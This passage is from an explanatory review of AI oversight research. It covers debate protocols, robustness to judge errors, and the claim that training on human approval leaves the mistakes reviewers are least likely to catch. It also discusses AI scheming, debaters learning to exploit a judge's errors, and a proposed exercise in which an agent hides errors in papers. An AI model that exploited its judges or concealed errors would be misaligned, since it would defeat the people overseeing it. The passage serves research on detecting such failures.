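Two later papers avoid the problem of rare topics by counting errors only among the answers an argument uses. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers are wrong. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people, though this helps mainly with slips.

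Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, make Alice lose if Bob can show that her argument depends too heavily on a few claims. In their example, a claim holds if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers can't be what she says they are. That is a quarter of those she counts as support:

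(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad paper if he picks one of them at random, and about a 96% chance with 11 independent picks. But if Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, so Bob can object and win immediately.

The number of debates needed rises quickly when each claim has to be broken down again. With three levels and a 25% chance at each, one debate catches a false claim with probability 1/64, and it takes about 190 debates to raise that to 95%. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions.

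Their proof also assumes the person answers the final question correctly. A robust argument still gives some protection when that answer is wrong. If the person accepts 66 of 99 papers, the claim remains true even if 16 of those acceptances are mistakes. But if the person wrongly trusts a statistical method popular in the field, they could easily accept more than 16 by mistake.

### AI research that passes human review

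Some developers hope that AI agents will do much of the work of making later AI systems safe. Each generation would help people estimate how likely the next is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that these estimates could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. When human approval is the training signal, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

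Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a batch of papers. Reviewers catch 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones, so they catch 50 in all. Training then reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch, which leaves 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch only 9 of the 50 that remain.

In this example, training has slightly reduced the number of missed mistakes, from 50 to 41, but the developers could become overconfident. If they still assume that reviewers catch half of all mistakes, they will conclude from the 9 that reviewers caught that only about 9 others got through, rather than 41.

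Training can also make mistakes harder to spot, as it did for the human evaluators in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study. The paper on automated alignment doesn't measure either effect in research. It accepts that human researchers also make undetected mistakes, but claims that AI agents' mistakes will be harder to find, partly because some won't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

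Correct studies can also support a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same assumption. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a new system isn't scheming, and each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least six are misleading is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten studies depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that all of them are misleading. A vote among identical raters has the same problem, and the paper argues that existing debate protocols don't handle it. A test for fragile arguments could miss it too, because ten studies that agree look robust.

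In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Here, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The agents would therefore need to be reliable at these judgments the first time, and more human approval can't establish that they are.

People designed PGR, one of the paper's examples, and AI agents now optimize it. If agents later design measures too, a flaw that reviewers miss in one could affect all the research that uses it.

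### Testing a protocol with a known set of errors

No published experiment appears to have tested Irving's protocol, with people or with an engineered judge. Carro and colleagues came closest, because they chose their judges' false beliefs. But their debaters argued for fixed positions, were not trained against the judges, and could not replace a judge's answers.

An engineered supervisor would make a direct test possible. The following design is only an illustration:

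1. Choose algebra problems with known answers that debaters can break into one-step questions.
2. Write a program that judges the one-step questions correctly, except for a chosen kind that makes up 1% of the steps in ordinary problems. It might, for example, always mishandle a minus sign in front of a bracket.
3. Train two language models to debate in front of this judge. Set ε to 0, 0.5%, 1% and 2% in separate runs, and repeat the runs with Bob's limit counted over ordinary questions and over the questions asked in debates.
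4. Compare the verdicts with the correct answers, and record every question the judge receives.

One comparison judge would make no errors, and another would make errors as often as the biased judge, but on randomly chosen questions. The experimenter could also train a student on the debate verdicts and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR). The supervisor's score would be the judge's accuracy without a debate, and the ceiling would be the accuracy of a student trained on correct verdicts.

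The record of questions would show whether the debaters had learned to exploit the judge. If the judge's error rate in debates rose from 1% to 30% and more false claims won, the shift in questions would have defeated the protocol. If false claims stopped winning but most true ones lost too, Dai's doubt about surviving arguments would look justified. Telling Bob the judge's error rule in some runs, as Anthropic's testbed proposal does with its student, would show whether failures come from the protocol or from Bob not knowing that rule.

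Algebra is very different from judging research, but more realistic tasks with known answers exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't, and finished research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. It also proposes having one team direct an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team uses AI to look for them. This would show which errors get past reviewers.

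A test with an engineered judge can show whether a protocol works when the judge's errors stay within the assumed limit. Researchers need experiments with people to find out whether human errors stay within that limit. AISI also wants researchers to test with human participants how much small changes to the inputs alter a protocol's results, and says it knows of no earlier work on this.
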